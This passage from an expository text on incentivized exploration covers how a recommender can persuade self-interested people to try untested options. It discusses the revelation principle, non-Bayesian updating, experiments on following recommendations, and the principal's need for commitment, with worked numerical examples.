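The same plan fails if more than about 64 per cent of agents are informed, but a more cautious one works for any share below 100 per cent. The principal sends agent 2 to arm 2 only if arm 1 paid less than 0.4, a recommendation that both informed and uninformed agents accept. It then recommends arm 2 with probability 0.7 in each round until someone tries it. An uninformed agent's expected loss from exploring is at most 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126, which is less than the expected gain of 0.128 from the cases where arm 2 has already paid 1 and arm 1 paid less than 0.4. If one agent in a hundred is uninformed, the principal waits about 140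 rounds on average for one who will explore. If every agent sees the history, no message can persuade any of them to explore.

### What fails in this example

Under the successful plan, the principal sends only the names of arms after the first round, but has to give up the requirement that every agent want to follow every recommendation.

Myerson's principle, in the version for agents with private information, still holds here if we treat what an agent has seen as the agent's type. A full menu would name an arm for uninformed agents and an arm for each history that an informed agent might have seen. But informed agents learn nothing from the principal, whose message depends only on the history and on coin flips. Every menu therefore lists, for each history, the arm that looks best given that history. The principal can leave those entries out and send only the name of the arm for uninformed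 agents.

This argument holds only if agents know how likely others are to be informed. Someone who hears a traffic report on the radio may not know how many earlier drivers heard it or how they interpreted it. Such an agent cannot assign probabilities to what earlier agents did, and so has no single expected reward for each arm. This is the main reason Chakarov and colleagues replace the usual assumption about behaviour.

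### Three assumptions about behaviour

The framework also lets agents consider several priors possible without assigning probabilities to them. It compares three kinds of behaviour, all based on undominated arms. An arm is undominated if no other arm always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

- Incentive-compatible: agents follow a recommendation if the arm is undominated whatever outside information they may have, even if other arms are undominated too.
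- Strongly incentive-compatible: agents are sure to follow a recommendation only if the arm is the only undominated one, whatever they may know.
- Pareto-optimal: agents may take any undominated arm, whatever the principal recommends, and the principal may send any kind of message.

Regret under each assumption is the worst case over all behaviour the assumption allows and all priors that agents consider possible. The next table shows which examples have a policy whose regret grows more slowly than T.

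| Theorem | What agents know | Strongly incentive-compatible | Incentive-compatible | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One prior under which the arms are tied | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | One prior, and half of them see the history | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | One prior, and all of them see the history | No | No | No |
| 5 | Two possible priors, two arms | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Two possible priors, three arms | No | Yes | No |

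Each row describes one example, so a "yes" does not mean that exploration is always possible in that setting. The noes under strong incentive compatibility also reflect the choice of examples. With uniform rewards and no outside information, the private plan gives every agent a strict reason to obey. Any policy that works under strong incentive compatibility also works with Pareto-optimal agents, because the recommended arm is then the only one they would consider.

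Theorem 2 uses the earlier example of unpredictable tie-breaking, where arm 1 always pays ½. In Theorem 5, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but agents don't know which is which. Neither arm dominates the other, so agent 1 may take either. The principal then recommends that arm to everyone afterwards if it pays 1, and the other arm if it pays 0. Agent 2 has a good reason to comply under both priors.

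Theorem 6 adds a safe option, arm 3, whose reward is 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability under both priors. Under one prior, arm 1 gives a reward of 0 and arm 2 gives 0.5, and under the other these rewards are swapped. If agents follow any undominated recommendation, the principal sends agent 1 to arm 3. If the reward is 0.55, all later agents take arm 3 too. If it is 0.25, the principal sends agent 2 to arm 1, and the result reveals which arm gives 0.5.

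Pareto-optimal agents may all take arm 3 forever, because arms 1 and 2 may each pay 0 while arm 3 pays at least 0.25. Nobody then tries arm 1 or arm 2, so the principal never learns which is better and cannot give later agents a reason to switch. Half the time, arm 3 pays 0.25 when another arm would have paid 0.5, so the average loss is 0.125 per agent.

When nobody has outside information, the lowest regret possible with incentive-compatible agents is no higher than with Pareto-optimal agents, by Theorem 1, the weaker reduction described earlier. Theorem 3 shows that it can be higher when agents have outside information. This is because the incentive-compatible standard requires both that agents defer to the principal whenever they reasonably can and that no agent could have grounds to refuse a recommendation. In the example with uniform rewards, the principal needs only the deference, and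 only from agents who have not seen the history.

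## Whether people reason as the reduction requires

Nearly all the agents so far have calculated expected rewards without error. Real people misjudge probabilities, misread instructions and resist advice that comes without reasons. The reduction from messages to arms requires people to reason well, and its central step, merging messages, can fail for someone who makes a common mistake when interpreting evidence.

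### What the proof asks of an agent

The proof makes six assumptions about agents, and each supports a particular step.

| Assumption | Step that needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share the principal's prior | Working out which arm each message leads to | The principal names an arm the agent would not have chosen |
| Agents know the policy | Working out which histories lead to "arm 2" | The recommendation has no definite meaning for the agent |
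| Agents update correctly | Merging messages | An arm that is best after each message may not be best after the merged one |
| Agents care only about expected reward | Comparing the arms by their means | The principal ranks the arms differently from the agent |
| Agents trust that earlier agents complied | Going from one round to the next | The data behind a recommendation are weaker than the agent assumes |
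| Agents break ties in a known way | Working out which arm each message leads to | The principal cannot predict the choice of an indifferent agent |

Risk neutrality is the easiest of these to relax. If a dinner can only be good or bad, the restaurant with the higher chance of a good dinner is the best choice for anyone, however cautious. For more varied rewards, Mansour and colleagues suggest accounting for risk aversion by changing the value of bad outcomes. The proof then works as before, but the principal has to know how cautious its agents are.

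Mansour and colleagues also assume that agents either trust the policy to be BIC or can verify this, perhaps through a third party. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* objects that this requires a lot of trust, and that checking the policy usually takes detailed knowledge of the algorithm and sophisticated Bayesian reasoning.

The assumption about earlier agents matters even to an agent who reasons perfectly. In the private plan for uniform rewards, the principal sends agent 2 to arm 2 if arm 1 paid less than 0.7. It sends agent 3 there if arm 2 has paid 1 or is still untried. Suppose that only a share c of agents follow a recommendation of arm 2, and that everybody knows this. When agent 3 hears "arm 2", its balance of gains and losses is

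0.182c + 0.035(1 − c) − 0.135.

The first term covers the cases where arm 2 has yielded 1. The second covers those where agent 2 refused although arm 1 had yielded less than 0.7, and the third covers those where arm 1 yielded more than 0.7. If c is below about 68 per cent, the total is negative and agent 3 should refuse too. Careless agents can therefore give careful ones a good reason to refuse.

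A principal may not know the agents' prior. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies this problem with one sender and one receiver. When the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior, the best signal persuades the receiver in more states of the world than it would if the sender knew the prior, but with a lower probability in each. Both can be worse off when the sender knows less.

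### When merging messages changes the choice

People often change their beliefs too little in response to evidence. One way to model this is to take the square root of the message's probability in each state before applying Bayes' rule. A message that is four times as likely in one state as in another then counts as only twice as likely.

Suppose restaurant 1 has one of three chefs, Ana, Ben or Carl, with equal probability. Dinner there is worth 1 if Ana or Ben cooks and 0 if Carl does. Restaurant 2 is worth 0.45 on average. The principal knows from reviews which chef restaurant 1 has. If it is Carl, the principal tells the next diner either "not Ana" or "not Ben", with equal probability. If it is Ana, the principal says "not Ben" a quarter of the time and otherwise names her. If it is Ben, the principal says "not Ana" a quarter of the time and otherwise names him.

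The last column of the table shows what happens if the principal merges "not Ben" and "not Ana" into a bare recommendation of restaurant 2.

| | "Not Ben" | "Not Ana" | "Restaurant 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the message if the chef is Ana | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Chance of the message if the chef is Ben | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of the message if the chef is Carl | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Restaurant 1's value to a Bayesian diner | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
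| Restaurant 1's value to a square-root diner | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Both diners go to restaurant 2 after "not Ben" and after "not Ana". The Bayesian diner also goes there after the merged message, because the merged value must be an average of the two separate values. The square-root diner goes to restaurant 1 instead. This diner's value is 0.41 after each separate message but 0.50 after the merged one, so the proof's averaging step does not apply.

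The square-root diner still responds fully to a message that rules something out. "Not Ben" rules out a good chef, and because the square root of zero is zero, the diner rules it out too. The merged message rules nobody out. It only makes Carl more likely, and the diner gives that kind of evidence too little weight.

The principal could get just as many visits to restaurant 2 from bare recommendations with a different policy, one that sends diners there whenever Carl is cooking, half the time when Ana is, and never when Ben is. An agent who hears "restaurant 2" is then in the same position as one who heard "not Ben" before. So bare recommendations can sometimes work as well when agents are biased, but the principal can no longer find the right ones by merging messages.

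### Which mistakes are harmless

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) work out which mistakes break the revelation principle when one sender tries to persuade one receiver. Their counterexample also has three equally likely states, but the receiver squares the probabilities and so overreacts to evidence.

In many standard models of bias, including the square-root rule, a receiver's final belief depends only on what the correct belief would have been. For such receivers, the revelation principle holds if the bias turns every average of two correct beliefs into some average of the two distorted beliefs, though the weights may change. With three or more states, this condition is also necessary if the bias never turns two different beliefs into the same one. Any rule that raises the probabilities to a power other than one violates it.

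Some common biases pass the test. One is updating correctly from the wrong prior, provided the sender knows that prior. Another is conservatism, where the receiver's belief moves only a fixed fraction of the way from the prior to the correct belief. With only two states, any bias passes if stronger evidence always leads to a stronger belief.

Even when merging is harmless, the bias may reduce exploration. Suppose an agent keeps a weight χ on the prior and puts only 1 − χ on the correct belief. The agent then follows a recommendation of arm 2 only if

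E[μ₂ − μ₁ | rec = 2] ≥ (μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰) · χ/(1 − χ).

In the uniform example, where the prior means are 0.5 and 0.4, a Bayesian agent 2 obeys if the principal recommends arm 2 whenever arm 1's reward was below 0.8. At χ = 0.5, agent 2 obeys only if that threshold is at most 0.6.

If agents have strong beliefs, a small bias can stop exploration. In the town where everyone has heard of three good dinners at restaurant 1, the prior means are 0.8 for restaurant 1 and 0.5 for restaurant 2. Suppose the principal knows restaurant 1's quality and never explores, recommending restaurant 2 only when it is the better choice. A diner who hears "restaurant 2" should then expect to gain 0.1 by going there. An agent with χ above one quarter still prefers restaurant 1, so the principal cannot begin to explore.

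Repeating a message can help with conservative agents. If χ is one half, a diner who gets a message proving that the chef is Carl raises the probability of Carl from one third to only two thirds. If the diner treats a repeat of the message as new evidence, the probability rises to five sixths. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who apply their bias to each message in turn. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that splitting a message into steps doesn't change what a sender can achieve when both sender and receiver are Bayesian.

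A bare recommendation is useless to some people. De Clippel and Zhang describe an extreme case, a receiver who learns nothing unless every possible message reveals the state completely. In the town with three chefs, a principal that always names the chef gets a diner like this to try restaurant 2 whenever Carl is cooking, which is a third of the time. A principal that only names a restaurant sends the same message whether Ana or Ben is cooking, so the diner ignores every message and always goes to restaurant 1.

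### How people respond to recommendations

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, tested recommendations on 2,600 people online. Participants played in groups of four and chose between options A and B, each with room for two people. A computer put the four in random order and gave each their choice if it still had room. Option A paid everyone 300 points. Option B paid each person a different amount, drawn separately, and there were two versions of the game:

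- In the balanced version, B paid 100, 300 or 500 points with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, so it was worth 300 on average.
- In the unbalanced version, B paid 0, 200 or 400 points with the same probabilities, so it was worth 200 on average.

Some participants knew only these odds, and some also knew exactly what B would pay them. The rest got a private recommendation from a computer that used everyone's payoffs to maximize the group total.

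The recommendation is informative because the computer recommends B to the two people who would earn the most from it. In the balanced version, someone who hears "B" should expect about 374 points from B, and someone who hears "A" should expect only about 226 from B, so both should follow the recommendation. In the unbalanced version, these figures fall by 100, so nobody should choose B, even after hearing "B".

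| | Should follow | Did follow |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, told "A" | 100% | 79.6% |
| Balanced, told "B" | 100% | 68.5% |
| Unbalanced, told "A" | 100% | 95.4% |
| Unbalanced, told "B" | 0% | 38.1% |

In the balanced version, recommendations should have produced the highest possible group total. Groups with recommendations averaged 1,262 points, and groups with full information, whose members knew their own payoffs, averaged 1,278. The difference was not statistically significant. Groups that knew only the odds averaged 1,195. In the unbalanced version, recommendations did no better than knowing only the odds, and full information did better than both. Simulations run before the experiment suggested that recommendations would beat full information only if at least 70 to 80 per cent of people followed them.

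Dasgupta and colleagues attribute much of the gap to misunderstanding. About 63 per cent of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. In the unbalanced version, 77 per cent of this group made the best choice, compared with 85 per cent of the other participants. But in the balanced version, where the theory implies that everyone should obey, misunderstanding the rules made no significant difference. When participants explained their choices, about half gave no sign of having used the recommendation. Many described weighing a safe option against a risky one, as if they had learned nothing about B from the recommendation.

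This game involves no exploration, and nobody learns from anyone else's result. It does test whether people can work out what a bare recommendation implies, and many did not. The balanced version also made this easy to act on, because A and B were worth the same beforehand, so even a small update should have been enough for a risk-neutral person to follow the recommendation. Dasgupta and colleagues calculate that, with reasonable attitudes to risk, people should still obey unless they keep a weight of 60 per cent or more on the prior. A bandit principal usually also has to overcome a gap between the prior means.

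The 68.5 per cent compliance with "B" is almost exactly the level below which agent 3 should refuse in the plan for uniform rewards. The situations differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a plan can be BIC in theory and still leave very little room for ordinary human error. Errors in the other direction would help the principal. In the unbalanced version, 38 per cent took an option that was worse for them on average, and such people could let a principal explore in ways that no BIC policy allows.

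Earlier experiments reviewed by Dasgupta and colleagues raise other doubts. Ziegler found in 2023 that private messages designed to outperform a public one in a strategic game did not, because people followed them less often. One reason was that people disliked complexity and being treated differently from others. A bandit principal also relies on private messages that treat people differently. In a 2014 matching experiment by Guillen and Hing, people were less likely to choose the correct strategy when they got advice, even correct advice, than when they got none.

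### Policies that need to know less

Mansour and colleagues' second algorithm, which they call detail-free, already works when priors differ and are only partly known. With two arms, it chooses which arm to exploit by comparing arm 1's average rating with arm 2's prior mean. Agents need not know their own priors exactly, as long as they know those priors fit the algorithm's parameters.

This flexibility can weaken the regret bound. The algorithm has a parameter N that must exceed a threshold set by the agents' priors, and a cautious principal will choose a large value. With two arms, the bound includes a start-up term of up to N + N², so raising N from 100 to 200 to be safe increases the term's maximum from 10,100 to 40,200.

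The most stubborn agents determine how fast the principal can explore. Suppose the principal knows the quality of restaurant 1, and some diners have heard of one good dinner there, some of three and some of nine. To hide one explorer, the principal needs a phase of 5 diners for the first group, 49 for the second and 9,217 for the third. If it cannot tell the groups apart and wants everyone to obey, it needs phases of 9,217 diners.

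Detail-free policies still require agents to draw the right conclusion from a recommendation alone. The principal can allow for small mistakes by leaving a margin, so that the recommended arm is better by more than the proof requires. For the diners who have heard of three good dinners, a phase of 49 makes restaurant 2 exactly as good as restaurant 1 after the message "restaurant 2". A phase of 98 makes it better by about 0.043, so a diner who misjudges the difference by less than that still obeys. The margin stays below 0.1 however long the phase is, because 0.1 is what the diner would gain if the principal never explored.

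*How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) reports 7,391 sales games that show why a margin may be necessary. A product is good with probability p and is then worth v to the buyer. Its price is c. The seller recommends every good unit and a fraction q of the bad ones, and a Bayesian buyer follows the recommendation as long as q is no higher than

s = (p/(1 − p)) · (v/c − 1).

When s is at least 1, the buyer should still buy even if the seller recommends everything. In those games, recommending everything raised sales from 61 to 81 per cent of the maximum, about half the predicted increase. When s was below 1, the buyer should have stopped buying, but sales fell by only about 7 percentage points.

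The seller did worst in games near the limit, where s was between 1 and 2. In those games, recommending everything reduced sales by 7 to 13 points in all three comparisons, and the gains came where s was above 2. These comparisons were not randomized and came after the main analysis, so they are weaker evidence than the rest. They suggest that a recommendation that only just satisfies the obedience condition may not persuade anyone in practice.

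### Showing agents data instead of an arm

*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* replaces the recommendation with data. Each agent sees the choices and rewards of some earlier agents and decides alone which arm to take. The principal fixes whose results each agent will see before round 1, so it cannot later select results that favor a particular arm. It also ensures that anyone who sees an agent's result sees everything that agent saw.

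Because of this second rule, agents can ignore the policy that produced the choices in the data. If the record shows that an earlier diner switched to restaurant 2, it also shows the bad dinners that caused the switch, so an agent doesn't have to wonder whether that diner knew something else. A Bayesian agent would reach the same conclusion from the data if the choices had been fixed in advance.

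The paper doesn't require agents to be Bayesian. It assumes that true means lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and that agents choose the arm with the highest estimate. Their estimates need to satisfy only two conditions:

- If the record has no results for an arm, the agent's estimate of that arm is at least 1/3.
- If it has n results for an arm, and n is at least some number N₀, the estimate is within 1/(16√n) of their average.

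Any estimate is allowed when there are between 1 and N₀ results, so N₀ measures how long early opinions can last. The second condition is fairly tight, since with 25 reviews a diner's estimate must be within 0.0125 of the average rating. A Bayesian who starts out thinking every quality is equally likely is sure to meet this condition only after about 250 reviews.

The simplest policy has two levels. The principal divides the early agents into many small focus groups. Each member sees all the earlier results from their own group and nothing else. Later agents see all the results.

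A focus group explores when its early diners have bad luck. If N₀ is 1 and the first diner has a bad dinner at restaurant 1, the second diner's estimate for restaurant 1 is below 1/16. The estimate for restaurant 2 is at least 1/3, so the second diner goes there. A bad dinner has a probability of at least 1/3, so at least a third of groups try both restaurants. If N₀ is 4, a switch may take four bad dinners in a row, which may happen in only one group in 81. With a million agents and N₀ equal to 1, the theorem requires about 24,000 groups of two, just under 5 per cent of the population.

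Like Kremer and colleagues' policy for noisy rewards, the two-level policy fixes the amount of exploration in advance and has regret of about T^(2/3). A third level makes exploration depend on the results, even though the principal still decides beforehand who sees what. The agents in the middle level form groups, and each group sees the results of a different set of focus groups. If one arm is much better, all the middle groups see this and choose it. If the arms are close, chance makes arm 1 look better to some groups and arm 2 to others, so both get more trials. Adding more levels of this kind reduces regret to about √T.

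| Levels | Regret grows roughly as | For a million agents, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| About log log T | √T | 1,000 |

The proofs for more than two levels use very large constants. With the group sizes in the three-level theorem, the middle level alone would have more than T agents unless T was above roughly 10²⁴. The theorem shows how fast regret can grow in principle, but its group sizes are impractical. The two-level policy is much closer to something a website could run.

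The focus groups must also stay separate. If everyone can see the results of a few celebrities who came first, there is a constant probability that the celebrities settle on the worse arm and everyone follows them. The two-level guarantee still holds if members of a group also see the results of a few outsiders, as long as no two groups see the same ones. Friends in different groups may notice that they have seen different reviews of the same restaurant, so the paper suggests putting people who know each other in the same group.

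### Why a fuller message can work better

Under the reduction, giving agents reviews of a restaurant is equivalent to giving them only its name, if they are Bayesian and share the principal's prior. Mansour and colleagues leave supporting information out of their messages partly for this reason, and partly because the information that is useful depends on the application.

The equivalence holds only for agents who could have done the calculation themselves. A diner who hears "restaurant 2" has to know the policy, imagine the histories that could have led to the message, and guess whether earlier diners obeyed. Reading twenty reviews is easier, because the diner only has to compare two averages and believe that nobody chose the reviews to mislead. People who can't reason through the recommendation may still be able to learn from the reviews, like the diner in the town with three chefs who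 learns only from complete information.

When agents see data, each also applies their own prior, which the principal doesn't need to know. That is why publishing arm 1's reward was the only approach that led to any exploration in the earlier example, where the principal overestimated the agents' opinion of arm 2.

But data cannot persuade everyone. In the earlier example, where restaurant 1's quality is never below 0.6, no selection of reviews will get Bayesian diners to try restaurant 2. The analysis of selective-disclosure policies excludes such cases by assuming that enough bad reviews will always change an agent's mind. Numerical tests in the same paper show that the price of exploration rises quickly with N₀. Strong beliefs therefore slow exploration whether the principal publishes reviews or names an arm.

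## Why the principal must be bound to its policy

An agent told "arm 2" interprets the message using the announced policy, which determines which results lead to that recommendation and how often. The obedience condition averages over those results, so it holds only if the principal follows the policy it announced. Mansour and colleagues use "power of commitment" for the assumption that the principal can bind itself to a policy and that agents trust it has done so. In the model of Kalvit and colleagues, the principal announces its policy and set of messages before the first agent arrives and cannot depart from them during the game. Slivkins names commitment and Bayesian rationality as the two assumptions behind the claim that the principal need only recommend arms.

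Nothing in the basic model enforces the principal's promise to follow its policy. Each agent sees a single message, and only the principal sees the history behind it, so no agent would notice if the principal departed from the policy.

### The temptation to cheat

In the two-value example, arm 1 is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and arm 2 has a mean of 0.5. A principal that knows arm 1's value and wants only to get arm 2 tried can succeed almost 80 per cent of the time. It recommends arm 2 whenever arm 1 is worth 0, and just under two thirds of the time when arm 1 is worth 1.

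Now suppose that arm 1 is worth 1 and the policy's random draw calls for recommending arm 1. The principal would rather recommend arm 2, because the agent would obey. This is true whenever the draw calls for arm 1, so a principal that can choose its message after seeing arm 1's value always recommends arm 2. Agent 2 can predict this, so the recommendation gives it no information about arm 1's value. Arm 1 still has an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.5 for arm 2, so agent 2 takes arm 1, and exploration falls from almost 80 per cent to zero.

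The principal would have done better by publishing arm 1's value, which leads agent 2 to arm 2 in 40 per cent of cases. Without commitment, it cannot convince the agent that arm 1 is worth 0 even when that is true, because it would say the same thing if arm 1 were worth more. More elaborate messages don't help, because the principal would always send whichever one led the agent to arm 2.

### When a benevolent principal is tempted

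A principal that maximizes total reward would not cheat in that example. No arm can yield more than 1, so the principal gains nothing by trying arm 2 once arm 1 has yielded 1. It has a reason to cheat when the known arm is good but another might be better, and enough agents are still to come.

In the example with a reward of 0.8 or 0.4 at restaurant 1 and 1 or 0 at restaurant 2, suppose restaurant 1 has given 0.8. A visit to restaurant 2 then lowers the next diner's expected reward by 0.3 and raises that of each later diner who follows the principal's advice by 0.1. With three such later diners, the total gain equals the loss. With more, the principal wants someone to explore restaurant 2, regardless of what it promised. No one comes after the last diner, so the principal wants exactly what that diner wants and doesn't need to commit to a policy for advising them.

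Suppose a thousand diners follow advice whenever they can believe it. The last four can trust the principal, because it gains nothing by misleading them. Diner 996 cannot trust it, because the principal would recommend restaurant 2 after either result, so that the four later diners could act on what it learned. The same is true of everyone before diner 996. They all ignore the advice and go to restaurant 1, and each loses 0.2 on average compared with the better restaurant. If the principal had published every result, the average loss would have been 0.05. If it had committed to a policy, it could have ensured that restaurant 2 was tried by diner 3 in every case, and the average loss would have been close to zero.

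### Between no commitment and full commitment

Economists call communication without commitment cheap talk. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, a sender learns the facts and then picks whatever message suits it best. Several arrangements lie between cheap talk and full commitment. The table applies them to the two-value example, again for a principal whose only goal is to get arm 2 tried. The rows about past advice and published totals assume that the principal faces many separate but similar problems, such as many towns with two restaurants each.

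| What agents can rely on | How often agent 2 tries arm 2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (cheap talk) | Never |
| Reviews that the principal can hide but not fake | 40% |
| A full public record of past advice and results | 40% |
| A policy that controls more than one message in three | Almost 80% |
| Published totals of the recommendations given | Almost 80% |
| A coarse rating of the accuracy of past advice | Almost 80% |
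| Full commitment | Almost 80% |

Cheap talk can work when the principal doesn't mind which of several arms the agent tries. Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid studied senders who care only about the receiver's action, and showed in 2020 that such a sender must be equally happy with the response to every message it uses. Suppose restaurant 1 is always worth 0.6, one of two new restaurants is worth 1 and the other 0, and the principal knows which is which. If the principal wants the diner to try a new restaurant and doesn't mind which, it has no reason to name the wrong one, so the diner can believe the recommendation.

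Reviews that the principal cannot forge also help. Without a binding policy, the principal will show agent 2 a reward of 0 from arm 1 and hide a reward of 1, so the agent correctly infers a reward of 1 when it sees no review. The result is the same as under full publication. To reach 80 per cent, the principal would have to bind itself to hide every reward of 0 and publish slightly more than a third of the rewards of 1, both of which are against its interest.

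### Partial commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) model partial commitment in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. The announced policy produces the message with probability ρ, and otherwise the sender revises it after learning the facts. Receivers know ρ but not which messages the sender has revised.

In the two-value example, the principal therefore says "arm 2" whenever it is free to choose. Suppose the announced policy is as strict as possible and recommends arm 2 exactly when arm 1 is worth 0. The probability that arm 1 is worth 0 and agent 2 hears "arm 2" is then 0.4, and the probability that arm 1 is worth 1 and agent 2 hears "arm 2" is 0.6(1 − ρ). The agent obeys if the first probability is larger, so ρ must exceed one third.

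Above that level, the principal loses nothing from partial commitment, because it can announce a stricter policy to offset its own cheating. With ρ = 0.8, it announces that it will recommend arm 2 in just under 58 per cent of the cases where arm 1 is worth 1, instead of 67 per cent. Including the messages it revises, it recommends arm 2 in just under two thirds of these cases, and agent 2 explores as often as under full commitment. Agents therefore don't need to be certain that a site follows its policy, as long as they know roughly how often it does. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) find more generally that persuasion is robust to imperfect commitment when the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique.

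### Publishing the totals

Outsiders often cannot see how a sender picks its messages, but they can count them. For example, universities publish grade distributions. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender cannot gain by switching to another policy that sends each message just as often.

In one example, 30 per cent of a used-car seller's cars are good, and a buyer wants at least an even chance of getting a good one. The seller gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With full commitment, the seller would pass every good car and three in seven bad ones, so that 60 per cent of all cars pass. But if buyers see only the share of cars that pass, the seller can fail all the good cars and pass bad ones in their place, which raises its average payoff from 1.2 to 1.5. Buyers foresee this, so the seller cannot sell any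 cars under a credible policy.

A school with the same proportions of strong and weak students has no such problem if it gets 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one. Passing a weak student in place of a strong one would lower its payoff, so the policy is credible. The school and the employer both prefer strong students to be hired over weak ones, whereas the seller and the buyer disagree about which cars should change hands.

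A bandit principal is in the same position as the school. If n later diners will benefit and nobody else would explore, sending a diner to restaurant 2 is worth 0.1 + 0.3n to a benevolent principal when restaurant 1 gave a reward of 0.4, and 0.1n − 0.3 when it gave 0.8. The first value is always higher, so a site that must make a fixed number of restaurant 2 recommendations will use them first in the towns where diners most want to hear them. In the two-value example, the principal doesn't care which towns people try arm 2 in, and Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible for a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the facts.

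Their model has one round and one receiver, so it covers a single recommendation per town, not a whole exploration policy. There is some evidence from practice, though. In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers, which regulated American brokers, made them disclose how their recommendations were distributed. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) reports that the share of "buy" recommendations then fell from 60 to 42 per cent, and that prices responded more strongly to those that remained.

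### Reputation

Best and Quigley ask how far a concern for future credibility can replace commitment. Their sender meets a new receiver in every period, and each receiver sees some of the sender's record. In their example, an online seller charges 2 for a product that is worth 3 to the customer one time in three and 1 otherwise. With commitment, the seller could call half of the bad products good and make a sale two thirds of the time. In a single period without commitment, customers don't believe the seller.

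Over many periods, customers can punish a bad review by ignoring the seller for a while, which makes honesty possible. An honest seller makes a sale a third of the time. Lying half the time earns the seller no more, because the seller will mix lies and truth only if the punishment for a lie cancels the profit from it. If one review in ten is wrong, customers also punish an honest seller by mistake, and the seller's average payoff falls from 0.33 to 0.30.

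The general theorem is that a patient sender can match full commitment only if receivers learn exactly what the facts were and the best policy involves no randomness. The policy for the two-value example is random, so a full public record supports only honest advice, and exploration stays at 40 per cent. Kremer and colleagues' threshold policy for fixed rewards meets the second condition, because arm 1's reward determines the recommendation.

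Best and Quigley's remedy is a review aggregator that publishes only a rating of "good" or "bad". A good phase lasts many periods and ends with a statistical test of the sender's claims against the facts. If the sender fails, the rating turns bad for a fixed time. Withholding the rest of the record makes the sender more credible, because receivers don't know when the next test is due and so can judge only the sender's average behaviour. The sender almost always passes, and the scheme brings payoffs as close as desired to those under full commitment. The published article, *Persuasion for the long run*, states that coarse summary statistics can support Bayesian persuasion without loss.

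Because the arms of a bandit stay the same from period to period, a site that opened its records so that diners could check its advice would also reveal the results it needs to keep private. The records it opens must therefore come from other bandits in which exploration has finished. A platform that launches in hundreds of towns or adds new product categories every month has such records, but a one-off medical trial does not.

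The contents of the records also matter. If a sender may be the kind that always keeps to its policy, and receivers see both past messages and the facts behind them, a patient sender can secure at least its full-commitment payoff. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) calls this a standard result and studies the harder case where receivers see only the messages. Users of a review site, for example, often know what the site recommended but not what data it had. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) models receivers who initially believe the announced policy but may switch to a rival explanation. With two states and two actions, if every action reveals the state, receivers almost surely end up believing in the policy the sender chose.

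A receiver in a repeated relationship can refuse to cooperate for a while to force the sender to be more honest, as *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out. The paper argues that persuasion in such relationships becomes much less effective without explicit commitment devices. A single agent who can wait may even make commitment unnecessary. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) describes an equilibrium in which the sender keeps supplying evidence because the listener would otherwise just wait for more. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) proves that when one agent decides when to stop and act, the principal always has an optimal plan that it will still want to carry out later. Neither result helps a bandit principal, because each of its agents makes one choice and leaves.

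### The revelation principle without commitment

When each agent acts only once, the principal still needs to send only the names of arms, even if it cannot commit to a policy. Merging the messages that lead to the same arm leaves agents willing to obey. It also gives the principal no new way to deviate, because the principal could already have led the agent to any of those arms by sending a different message. Without commitment, however, the recommendation after every history must also be the one the principal prefers to make at that moment. This second condition causes the collapse in the two-value example.

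The revelation principle changes when agents have private information and meet the designer again. Suppose a subscriber values a monthly service at $100 or $60, with equal probability, and the seller can commit to this month's terms but not to next month's price. If the subscriber truthfully reports a value of $100, the seller will charge $100 next month. Claiming $60 would save the subscriber $40, so the subscriber has a reason to lie.

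Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz gave the first general analysis of this problem in 2001. They assumed that the designer sees the agent's report, and showed that the designer can still ask only for the agent's type but can no longer assume that the agent answers truthfully. In 2007 they added a device that receives the agent's report and passes only part of it to the designer. This makes truthful reporting possible again in a model with one period, but they did not identify what the device should pass on.

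*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) answers this with mechanisms in which the agent reports truthfully to a device, and the device sends the designer a belief, meaning a probability for each possible type. It proves that these mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism, even over infinitely many periods. In the example, if the subscriber's value is $100 with probability p, the seller earns p × $100 on average by charging $100, and earns $60 by charging $60. The lower price is at least as good when p is at most 60 per cent. A device that never raises the seller's belief above 60 per cent therefore gives the subscriber no reason to lie.

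Beliefs are the right messages because the designer's next move depends on what it believes. Unlike a committed designer, it must also want to offer the terms that the plan assumes in each period. This matters for a recommendation site when customers with private tastes return, because a diner who admits to liking expensive restaurants may worry about what the site will recommend next time.

### Commitment in the laboratory

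Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested the role of commitment with 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced how its message would depend on the colour, then saw the ball and could revise the plan. The announced plan produced the message with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the group, and otherwise the revised plan did. In half the groups the sender could lie. In the rest, the sender could only tell the truth or withhold it. Each student played 25 rounds with changing partners.

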